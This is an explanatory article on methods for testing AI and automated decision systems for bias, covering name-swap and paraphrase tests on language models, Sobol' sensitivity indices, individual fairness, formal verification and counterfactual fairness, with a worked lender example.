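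Sensitivity to wording can also differ between groups. MIT News reports on a study, with Marzyeh Ghassemi of the MedPerturb team as senior author, in which non-clinical changes to the text more often altered treatment recommendations for female patients. As a result, the models wrongly advised a higher percentage of women not to seek care. A baseline averaged over all patients would hide this disparity in the general noise, so testers should calculate the paraphrase flip rate separately for each group.

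### When names matter but no group gains

Model X has a directional gap, whereas Model Y is unstable. In *Bias in the Tails*, Huy Nghiem and colleagues looked for both patterns in résumé summaries. They had four models summarise each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of race and sex, twice per name with different random seeds. After filtering, 928,568 summaries remained. The first three sentences of each summary covered the candidate's experience, and the fourth explained how well it suited the job. The summaries almost never contained the candidate's name.

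The factual sentences stayed mostly stable. The fourth varied more, particularly in agency, the researchers' term for how far it presents the candidate as someone who takes charge. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's name. An automatic classifier gave the two sentences agency scores of 0.08 and 0.90. The wording seems to differ much less than the scores do, which is a reason to treat the classifier's scores with some caution.

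To separate the effect of the names from random variation, Nghiem and colleagues set a threshold at the change in agency that only 5% of repeat runs with the same name exceeded. With Gemma, switching between an Asian man's name and a White woman's name exceeded this threshold nearly twice as often. The large changes went in both directions, with 4.6% of switches in one and 5.0% in the other, so the average difference was almost exactly zero. With GPT-4o-mini, switching names between any two groups exceeded the threshold at most about 6% more often than repeat runs did.

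The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate candidates for fit on a ten-point scale, using summaries that Gemma had written. When the judges read the original résumés, scores differed slightly but consistently between groups. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated Black and Hispanic women highest and White and Asian men lowest. When the judges saw only the fourth sentence of the summary, the differences between groups became negligible, but scores for the same candidate became less stable. The share of candidates whose eight scores spanned two points or more rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and from 8.1% to 20.6% with Gemma. Using only the fourth sentence would therefore look better in an audit of group averages, even though a candidate's score depended more on which version the judge read.

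When the judges were given the full summary, which included the facts, these shares fell back to 5.9% and 8.3%, close to the figures for the original résumés. But the fourth sentence still made the scores less stable. Among the tenth of candidates whose fourth sentences varied most in agency, GPT-4o-mini's scores spanned two points or more in 15.2% of cases for the full summary, compared with 7.2% for the résumés.

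It is less clear how much of the instability comes from race and sex. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an extreme shift, repeating the query with the same name also produced one. Changing the name mostly made already unstable cases worse. An employer could therefore run every résumé twice under the same name and send the ones with unstable results to a person, without knowing any applicant's race or sex.

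Nghiem and colleagues also found that extreme shifts were less common between two names of the same race, and took this as evidence that the demographic contrast mattered. However, they used one surname per race, so only a switch between races changed the surname as well as the first name. Since longer edits tend to cause more flips, part of the difference may reflect the amount of text that changed. Names from the same group with different surnames would have provided a better baseline.

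Nghiem and colleagues point out that tests for disparate impact would not detect this kind of harm, because no group loses on average.

### Dividing up a directional gap

When a gap does have a direction, the tester can try to find out which part of the edit causes it. Keita and colleagues did this for their salary gap of 0.98% to 2.82% in favour of male versions. In their experiment on 300 résumés, they paired each identity header (name, honorific and pronouns) with each set of gendered descriptors, so the separate effects of header and descriptors add up to the whole gap. These are the results for models playing an ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions:

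| Model | Male header | Male-coded descriptors | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The descriptors raised the estimate in every model, and again when the models played a senior HR expert. This is not necessarily gender bias. In one example, the male version was a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager", and a recruiter might reasonably expect the two to earn different salaries. The header effect is better evidence that a model reacts to gender itself, and GPT-4o-mini showed no clear header effect.

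The wording of the question also affected the gap. Keita and colleagues sometimes told the models to estimate the salary "based on the name only", although the models still received the whole résumé. This instruction widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap rose from $899 to $1,774. The instruction may lead a model to rely on the name, so the researchers treat it as a stress test, not as a measure of normal use.

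They also checked whether the gap depended on how they analysed the data. They used a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices. They combined three rules for which answers to keep, four caps on the salary, two ways of handling extreme values and two ways of grouping the data, which made 48 specifications. The gap favoured the male versions in all 48, for every model, role and racial or ethnic group.

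This makes it very unlikely that the gap is an artefact of data cleaning. It is weaker evidence about wording, because all 48 specifications reuse the same answers to the same prompts. The racial groups also shared one set of gendered descriptors, so their results do not independently confirm the gap. To learn whether the gap depends on those descriptors, a tester would have to write new ones and query the models again.

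## What does sensitivity analysis show when all the inputs are varied?

A swap test measures how much a decision depends on one attribute. Sensitivity analysis measures this for every input, including inputs that matter only in combination. Fairness researchers have borrowed most of its methods from engineers, who use them to find out which uncertain inputs have the largest effect on a simulation's results.

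### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from one applicant, x, and changes input i by an amount Δ while keeping the others fixed. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, define the "elementary effect" of that input as

$$EE_i(x)=\frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_d)-f(x)}{\Delta}$$

where d is the number of inputs. As Δ shrinks, this approaches the partial derivative of f with respect to that input, and the derivatives for all the inputs make up the gradient. Someone with access to the model's code can calculate the whole gradient for at most about six times the cost of running the model once. Gradients suit a credit score better than a yes-or-no decision, which doesn't change at all until it flips.

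These methods are local, so their results depend on the starting point. An applicant to the example lender might have a low income and live outside the favoured postcode. If the tester raises only her income or changes only her postcode, the lender still refuses her. Both elementary effects are zero, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that neither input matters, although the lender uses nothing else. If the tester starts from an approved applicant, lowering the income or moving the applicant outside the favoured postcode leads to a refusal, and both inputs seem decisive.

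The Morris method deals with this by repeating the exercise from many random starting points and averaging the results. With R starting points and d inputs, it needs R(d + 1) model runs. Testers usually average the absolute size of the effects, because increases and decreases could otherwise cancel out. For the lender, changing income reverses the decision for the half of applicants who live in the favoured postcode, and changing postcode reverses it for the half who have a high income. The average effect is therefore 0.5 for each input. This shows that both inputs matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of each one alone from their effect together.

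### Dividing up the variance

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', make that separation. The tester varies all the inputs together and works out how much of the variance in the output comes from each. A decision that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). The lender approves 25% of applicants, so the variance of its decisions is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

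The first-order index is the share of this variance that one input accounts for on its own:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X)\mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

The lender approves half of the applicants with a high income and none of those with a low income. The variance of these two averages is 0.0625, which is a third of the total variance of 0.1875. By the same calculation, postcode accounts for another third. The last third comes from the interaction between income and postcode, since a high income helps only in the favoured postcode.

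The total index includes every interaction that involves the input:

$$T_i=\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

Here X with the subscript ∼i means all the inputs except i. Income and postcode each have a total index of 2/3. The totals add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

For a yes-or-no decision, an input's total index is half its flip rate divided by the variance of the decisions. To find the flip rate, the tester takes random applicants and redraws that input for each, keeping the others fixed. The numerator of the index is half the average squared change in the output, and the squared change is 1 if the decision flips and 0 if it doesn't. Redrawing income flips a quarter of the lender's decisions, because half the applicants live in the favoured postcode and half of those get a different income. Income's total index is therefore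 0.125 divided by 0.1875, or two thirds.

The indices depend on both the model and the distribution of applicants. If 90% of applicants lived in the favoured postcode, independently of income, the first-order index would be 0.82 for income and 0.09 for postcode, even though the lender's rule would be the same. Testers often don't know the distribution of inputs very well. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, propose reweighting the existing results, without running the model again, to find the small change in the assumed distribution that would alter an index most.

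### Fairness definitions as sensitivity measures

A tester who knows each applicant's group can calculate the first-order index for group membership, even though the lender never receives it as an input. Approval rates of 0.4 and 0.1 in two groups of equal size have a variance of 0.0225. Dividing this by the total variance in decisions, 0.1875, shows that group membership accounts for 12% of that variance, an index of 0.12.

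With two groups, the numerator is the squared gap in selection rates multiplied by each group's share of the applicants. It is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal, which is demographic parity. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) shows that several other fairness definitions also require some measure of sensitivity to be zero. In the table, S is the applicant's group, X is income and postcode, and Y is whether the applicant would repay.

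| Fairness definition | Quantity that must be zero | Value for the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\mathrm{Var}(E[f\mid S])$ | 0.0225 |
| No effect of group among otherwise identical applicants | $E[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X)]$ | 0 |
| Equalised odds | $E[\mathrm{Var}(E[f\mid S,Y]\mid Y)]$ | 0.045 or 0 |
| Equal overall error rates | $\mathrm{Var}(E[\text{error}\mid S])$ | 0.0225 or 0 |

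In the last two rows, the first value applies if exactly the people with a high income would repay, and the second applies if only those who also have a favoured postcode would. The lender is fair by some of these measures and unfair by others, so a tester who chooses a sensitivity measure also chooses a definition of fairness.

A disparity can be large even when the index is low. If group B made up only 2% of applicants and approval rates stayed the same, the index for group membership would fall from 0.12 to below 0.01, but the gap would still be 30 points. First-order indices can also miss discrimination that depends on two attributes at once. Suppose a lender approves only older women and younger men, and all four combinations of age and sex are equally common. Women and men then have the same approval rate, as do older and younger applicants, so both first-order indices are zero. The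 total index is 1 for each attribute, because age and sex together determine every decision.

### When the inputs are correlated

The usual interpretation of Sobol' indices assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are, an input's total index can't be smaller than its first-order index, and the difference measures interactions. That interpretation no longer holds if the tester lists group as a third input to the lender's model. The first-order index for group is 0.12, but its total index is zero, because group makes no difference once income and postcode are fixed. Adding group also lowers the total index for postcode from 0.67 to 0.43, even though the lender hasn't changed, because an applicant's group reveals a lot about her postcode.

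Bénesse and colleagues therefore use four indices for each input: a first-order and a total index that include its correlations with other inputs, and another pair that exclude them. Influence that appears only in the first pair reaches the output through other inputs, which they call a "bouncing" effect. In the lender example, group has a first-order index of 0.12 with correlations and zero without, so all of its influence goes through postcode. They match the second row of the table to the total index with correlations, but give the formula for the total index without correlations. These two indices are equal when the inputs are independent, but in the lender example the total index for group is at least 0.12 with correlations and zero without.

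The same method can reveal proxies in real data. Bénesse and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used a related index that takes account of the whole distribution of outputs and found that sex had an important influence through other inputs.

In the paper's example of college admissions, women and men apply to different departments, some of which are more competitive. An index can show that sex affects admissions only through the choice of department, but not whether that indirect influence is acceptable. The causal interpretation also assumes that nothing else in the analysis causes the protected attribute, an assumption that hidden confounding could undermine.

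### A limit for every pair of people

Sobol' indices are averages, so they can hide very different treatment of a few similar people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead set a limit for every pair of people x and y:

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

M(x) is the set of probabilities the system gives to the possible decisions about x, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the probabilities of a yes. The other distance, d, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how different the two people are for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on d and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

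A system can meet this limit by giving everyone the same chance, but that would be useless to most lenders. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule that best serves the decision-maker among those that meet the limit. The limit is very strict for a system that simply approves or refuses, because every approved applicant must be at the maximum distance from every refused one.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. If d counts only income, the distance between two high earners in different postcodes is zero, and the example lender breaks the rule by approving one and refusing the other. If a different postcode is enough to put two people at the maximum distance, the same decisions comply.

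The choice of d also determines whether fairness to individuals leads to equal selection rates for groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that it does only if the "earthmover" distance between the groups is small. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the other. The lender's two groups have identical incomes, so if only income counts, the distance is zero and any compliant rule must approve both groups at the same rate. If postcode counts fully, 60% of group A would have to move the maximum distance, and approval rates under a compliant rule could differ by up to 60 percentage points.

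Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public and open to debate. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they acknowledge that justifying access to it is one of the hardest parts of their approach. According to *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021), Ilvento proposed a human arbiter as another option.

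Most testing software avoids the problem by treating two people as similar if they match on everything except the protected attribute. The example lender passes under this definition, which *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls too permissive because of proxies such as zip codes.

### Searching for discriminatory inputs

With this narrow definition, software can search for unfair decisions automatically by generating inputs and running a swap test on each one. If the swap changes the decision, researchers call the input an individual discriminatory instance. There are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion.

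The tools therefore differ mainly in how they choose which inputs to test. For example, according to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), Themis samples inputs at random, while NeuronFair uses information about a network's neurons to guide its search.

It is normally hard to know how much a search has missed. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, found a way to count every discriminatory input for one common type of model, a set of decision trees whose outputs the model adds together. The trees divide all possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same result. The software can therefore compare boxes instead of individual people. The researchers then gave four search tools an hour on each model. These are three of the results:

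| Model and protected attribute | Share of inputs that are discriminatory | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, gender | 2.19% | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.04% | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| Law students | 0.09% | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |

AFT found the most discriminatory inputs in the first model and none in the third. A tester who had used only AFT or SG on the law students' model could have concluded that it was fair, although almost one input in a thousand was discriminatory. The exact count took less than four minutes.

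Even an exact figure for the share of possible inputs whose predictions change may not describe the people a system will be used on, because many combinations of inputs are rare or absurd. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested both real records and randomly generated ones. In a network that predicts reoffending, changing the person's age altered the prediction for 45% of the real records but only 11% of the random ones. In a credit-risk network, changing gender altered the prediction for 2.6% of the real records and 7.4% of the random ones.

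A looser definition of similarity also causes problems for search tools. Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves anyone who earns at least £30,000. If the tester treats people whose incomes differ by up to £100 as similar, a man on £30,000 and a woman on £29,950 form a discriminatory pair. Zhao and colleagues explain that such pairs are unavoidable whenever a decision depends on a continuous input such as income. They therefore also count only cases in which the model's confidence is above a threshold, which leaves out people close to the cut-off.

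Tests for language models can also be generated automatically. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale and Catolino (2025) generate variants of a prompt and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They report that this detects unfair behaviour more reliably than earlier methods, but these tests also need a paraphrase baseline.

### Proving that there are none

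Formal verification can go further than a search because it can prove that no input in a defined range is discriminatory. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the method with a small network that makes hiring decisions from an interview score of 1 to 5, zero to five years of experience and the applicant's sex. These inputs give 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex.

The software first calculates the range of outputs that the network could produce for any woman, and then the range for any man. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, this proves that the network treats all 30 pairs alike. Here they don't, so the software splits the applicants by interview score and repeats the calculation. This proves equal treatment for the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and a further split proves it for the six with a score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include a real violation.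 When both applicants have a score of 1 and three years of experience, the network accepts the woman and rejects the man.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 32 networks and found discriminatory inputs in every one. Their largest network had 10,000 hidden neurons but only six inputs. The networks with 13 to 20 inputs had at most 300 hidden neurons. For one of these, the method certified only 19% of possible inputs as fair and left the rest undecided.

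Twenty-five of the 32 networks came from an earlier study, *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022). According to *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), *Fairify* proved 19 of them unfair for at least some inputs, verified none as fair and left six undecided. The newer results mean that those six were also unfair for some inputs.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with decision trees. They proved that no discriminatory inputs existed for three of the ten combinations of model and protected attribute they tested. The proofs took less than a tenth of a second, presumably because the trees never used the attribute. Their models had 50 trees with at most three levels of questions each, and the computation needed grows steeply with model size.

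These models are tiny compared with language models. The 10,000-neuron network has about nine million weights if its ten layers are equal in size, whereas Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) proposes a framework for formal fairness certificates for language models, but the proofs described here would not scale to a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

Developers can also use verification to repair a network. Ma and colleagues took small networks from the earlier verification studies and adjusted their weights until they could prove that the decisions for 100 chosen people, and everyone similar to them, no longer depended on the protected attribute. Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the share of real records with discriminatory decisions fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, and average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. The guarantee covers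 only those 100 people and others similar to them. After the repair for race in the census data, changing race still altered 1.5% of the predictions.

Zhang and Sun instead build the guarantee into training. They start with a network they can prove is fair, which is easy when it doesn't yet need to be accurate, and train it with a method that keeps it provably fair at every step.

Such a proof rules out disparate treatment far more convincingly than a sample of matched pairs. But it doesn't cover proxies, so a verifier would certify the example lender for 100% of inputs. Some tests, such as those in *Fairness Invariants* (2026), also update the inputs that depend on the protected attribute, as in a structural counterfactual.

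### Differences in robustness between groups

A system is robust if small changes to an input, such as a typing error in someone's income, don't change its output. A system can select two groups at equal rates but be less robust for one of them. Suppose 30% of group B's applicants and 10% of group A's score within five points of the cut-off. A five-point error could then reverse three times as large a share of decisions in group B as in group A.

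*FairSAM* (2025), a paper on image classification, reviews earlier studies which found that models are less robust for some demographic groups than for others, and that some groups are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to cause an error. *GF-Score* (2026) compared ten image categories instead of groups of people, and found that "cat" was the least robust category in 13 of 17 models. This shows that average robustness can hide large differences between categories, but it provides little evidence about race or sex.

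Robustness and fairness can conflict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that training a model on deliberately altered inputs, the main way to make it more robust, can widen the differences in accuracy between categories. Measures to reduce bias can leave training examples closer to the cut-off on average, which makes their classifications easier to flip.

A fair system should be sensitive to some inputs. A lender's decisions should depend on whether people can repay, just as some medical advice should depend on sex. Zhao and colleagues treat robustness across all inputs as a form of fairness, whereas Kim and colleagues call robustness and fairness "fundamentally different". They disagree mostly about how large a change the system should withstand. If no change of any size may affect the decision, the system has to treat everyone identically, whatever their circumstances.

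Low sensitivity can itself be unfair. In the lender example, changing income reverses the decision for 80% of group A but only 20% of group B, because the lender considers income only for applicants from the favoured postcode. By this measure its decisions are more robust for group B, but only because it would refuse the other 80% of that group whatever they earned.

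## What changes when group membership is allowed to affect the other inputs?

The example lender passes a swap test because an applicant relabelled from group B to group A keeps her old postcode. But 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the favoured postcode, so if she had belonged to group A all along, she might well have lived somewhere else. A structural counterfactual lets her postcode change too, so the tester needs a theory of what group membership affects, and how.

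### Causal graphs and structural equations

Testers usually write the theory down as a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The lender's graph has arrows from group to postcode, from postcode to the decision, and from income to the decision. It has no arrow from group to income, because incomes are the same in both groups, and none from group to the decision, because group is not one of the model's inputs.

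The graph doesn't show how strong each effect is. Structural equations specify this by computing each variable from the variables with arrows into it and from unobserved background factors. In the lender example, suppose each applicant has a number U, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which represents everything apart from group that determines where they live. A member of group A lives in the favoured postcode if U is below 0.8, and a member of group B if U is below 0.2. These equations reproduce the 80% and 20% shares.

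Switching everyone's group while holding U fixed changes the postcode for the 60% of applicants whose U is between 0.2 and 0.8. Half of them have a low income, so the lender refuses them either way. The decision changes for the other half, so the flip rate is 30%, compared with zero in the swap test.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a definition. A system is counterfactually fair if a person would have had the same chance of each decision as a member of another group:

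$$P(f_{S\leftarrow s}=y\mid X=x,S=s)=P(f_{S\leftarrow s'}=y\mid X=x,S=s)$$

Here S is the person's group, X is the rest of their data, and the subscript S ← s′ means that the tester has set the group to s′ and let that change affect the other inputs. Both sides are about the same real person, who belongs to group s and has data x.

The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Take a group B applicant with a high income whom the lender refused because of her postcode.

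1. Abduction: infer her background factors from her data. Her postcode shows that her U is at least 0.2, so every value from 0.2 to 1 is equally likely.
2. Action: set her group to A.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream. She now lives in the favoured postcode if her U is below 0.8, which has a probability of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

Her chance of approval rises from 0 to 0.75, so the lender is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that a system is fair in this sense if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, directly or indirectly. A lender that considered only income would therefore be counterfactually fair and approve half of each group.

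Removing the protected attribute from the inputs can make a system less fair by this definition. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone overcharges that group. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can work out how much of the preference for red is due to race and charge only for the rest. Its premiums are then counterfactually fair, but they would fail a swap test, because changing a driver's recorded race while keeping her car the same changes her premium. The example lender passes the swap test but is not counterfactually fair.

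### The law-school example

Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades (GPA), entrance exam scores (LSAT), race and sex. They assumed that race and sex affect GPA and LSAT scores, so they could not use either directly.

They built two fair predictors instead. "Fair K" assumes that an unobserved level of knowledge, unrelated to race and sex, influences all of a student's scores. It estimates this level and predicts from it alone. "Fair Add" first predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and then uses only how far each student's actual results were above or below those predictions.

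| Predictor | Based on | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | The parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full predictor's, a fairly small loss of accuracy. To test the two ordinary predictors, the researchers used the knowledge model to generate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the unaware one. Changing sex made little difference, because sex hardly affected the scores in the fitted model.

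All of this assumes that the knowledge model is true. If it isn't, the generated students are not what the real students would have been, and the experiment would not reveal the error. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

### What data on applicants cannot settle

The lender example shows why. The equations above use one number U for both groups, and low values lead to the favoured postcode in each. But other equations fit the same applicants equally well. A person's postcode in group A might be unrelated to the one they would have had in group B. Or the relationship might be reversed, so that the people who would live in the favoured postcode as members of B (those with U above 0.8) are exactly the ones who would not as members of A.

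| Equations for postcode | Decisions that change with the group | Chance that the refused group B applicant would have been approved in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Same U, low values favoured in both groups | 30% | 0.75 |
| A separate, unrelated number for each group | 34% | 0.80 |
| Same U, low values favoured in A and high values in B | 50% | 1 |

All three versions give exactly the same 1,000 applicants, so no amount of data on applicants could tell them apart.

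Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the limits within which such a probability must lie. Let r be the refusal rate among high-income applicants, which is 0.8 in group B and 0.2 in group A. If nothing else influences both group and refusal, the probability that a refused member of B would have been approved in A satisfies

$$\frac{\max(0,\;r_B-r_A)}{r_B}\;\le\;P\;\le\;\frac{\min(r_B,\;1-r_A)}{r_B}$$

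For the lender, this gives limits of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.8/0.8 = 1. Further assumptions can narrow the range. If belonging to group B never helps anyone live in the favoured postcode, the answer is exactly 0.75. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal graph can also tighten such limits.

A range is sometimes enough. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted a doubled risk as showing that a cause was "more probable than not". The lender's refusal rate is four times as high in group B, and the probability that group caused a refusal there is at least 0.75, well above one half. The range is less helpful for working out how many decisions depended on group, which could be anything from 30% to 50%.

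Moving everyone from B to A raises approvals by 30 percentage points under all three sets of equations, so considering only the average effect would avoid the problem. Kusner and colleagues reject the average effect as a definition of fairness, because an average of zero could conceal strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

With real data, the limits can be very wide. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, 2025) sampled many causal models that fit the data on COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. They report the range that contains 95% of the results. The effect of being male rather than female on the chance of a high score, through variables such as prior convictions, had a range of −6 to +17 percentage points, so even its direction is uncertain.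 For age, the part of the gap due to common causes had a range almost 42 points wide. These ranges also depend on how the method weights the models that fit the data, so a true value could lie outside them.

### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness, in its basic form, treats every effect of the group as unfair. Even if the example lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would still be counterfactually unfair, because group affects postcode and postcode affects repayment. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that a person's higher risk of default may itself result from unfair treatment outside that person's control.

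Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, grants that the risk remains and that a loan may not be good for such an applicant. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, suggests spreading the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. A lender without such support can reasonably object to a definition that forbids accurate predictions.

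Path-specific fairness is a compromise in which the tester labels each route from group to outcome as allowed or forbidden, and counts only the effect along the forbidden routes. In the college admissions example from the previous section, the tester might allow the route through choice of department and forbid a direct effect of sex on the decision. The calculation treats the person as a member of one group on the forbidden routes and of the other group on the allowed ones. The example lender has only one route, through postcode, so the forbidden effect is zero if a regulator allows that route and the full 30 points if the regulator forbids it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whether the regulator judges an effect through postcode to be acceptable.

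*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies the method to résumé screening. It allows effects that pass through education and years of experience (the "business-necessity" route) but forbids those that pass through name and address (the "redlining" route). The rest is the direct effect, and the three add up to the total effect of sex or race on the score.

This kind of analysis needs applicants whose characteristics go together as they do in real life, links that a swap test deliberately breaks. Real résumé collections rarely record race or sex, so Yu and colleagues built 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. They took combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. They then matched first names to sex and age, and surnames to race. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into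 a résumé in three formats: text, an image, and an image with a generated photo. AI models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for fit with the job. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models for each combination gave 120 cases.

Both indirect routes had statistically significant effects in 53 of the 120 cases. In six cases, the direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have revealed neither. In another six, the only significant effect ran through qualifications, and in six more, through name and address. With 120 cases, some of these results may be false positives.

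The direct effect was significant in 49 of the 80 cases without a photo, although none of those résumés stated the applicant's sex or race. A model can react to sex in such a résumé only through something written there, most obviously the name, and an effect that passes through the name should count as redlining, not as a direct effect. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models infer the attribute from names or education and then use it. But they merged the values of variables with many categories, presumably including names, before estimating the effects, and any effect of the information lost in merging would be counted as direct. The split between "direct" and "redlining" effects is therefore less reliable than the finding that the models respond to something other than qualifications.

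The photos are a clearer case because they do show the attribute. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. Yu and colleagues have not yet planted a known bias along one route as a positive control. They stress that which routes to allow depends on law and context.

### When the causal model leaves something out

The analysis so far assumes that the causal graph is correct. A common mistake is to omit a confounder, an unobserved cause that two variables share. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies sensitivity analysis to the assumption that the graph omits no confounders.

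They return to the law-school data, with a graph in which race affects GPA and LSAT, and GPA affects LSAT. Each score also has an error term for everything else that influences it. Their Model A assumes that the two error terms are unrelated. Model B lets them have a correlation p, as they might if expensive tutoring raised both scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit Model A and train a predictor on its error terms. If Model A is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
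2. Choose a value of p and fit Model B to the same data.
3. Use Model B to work out what each student's GPA and LSAT would have been with a different race.
4. Put these scores through the predictor from step 1 and compare the results with the original predictions.

The measure of counterfactual unfairness is the average squared difference,

$$\text{CFU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-\hat y_i')^2$$

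where ŷ is the prediction for the real student and ŷ′ the prediction for the counterfactual one. The tester repeats this for many values of p and plots the results. Since the data generally can't reveal the true p, an expert has to judge how much confounding is plausible. When more than two inputs might share causes, the software searches for the combination of correlations, up to a chosen limit, that makes the unfairness greatest.

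On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first jump comes from a slight misfit in the model and the last from numerical problems. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The researchers found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, using race as the protected attribute and predicting health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation.

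At every level of confounding, the fair predictor scored better than two ordinary predictors, one that used race as an input and one that did not. This is weaker support for the fair predictor than it seems, because the researchers scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's own, rather than by changing people's race under Model B. That method favours the fair predictor from the start. Both experiments also leave out confounders that link race to the other inputs.

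### Does it amount to equal selection rates?

Counterfactual fairness is harder to check than demographic parity because it requires a causal model that nobody can fully verify, rather than just a table of decisions by group. The extra difficulty is justified only if counterfactual fairness adds something to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it adds very little.

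They argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity imply each other. A counterfactually fair system bases its decisions on background factors, which they assume have the same distribution in every group, so its decisions must also have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they take any system that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the background factor. That output is unrelated to group, as a background factor should be, and a rule that repeats it gives the same answer whatever the group.

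Silva objects to the second half, because calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. To illustrate, suppose a new lender with the same applicants approves high-income members of group A who live in the favoured postcode, and high-income members of group B who live outside it. It approves 40% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. If the same low values of U are favoured in both groups, switching groups changes 20% of its decisions. If the relationship is reversed, as in the last row of the earlier table, switching groups changes none. The same decisions about the same applicants are therefore counterfactually fair only in the second case.

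Rosenblatt and Witter accept that, once someone has specified the causal model, a system can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. They claim that a tester who may choose the model could clear any system with equal selection rates, which would include this odd lender. That is a good reason not to let testers choose the model. They also report that two simple methods for equalising predictions between groups did better than three methods for counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that one of the three was not a counterfactual fairness method, because it only dropped the protected attributes and kept every other input.

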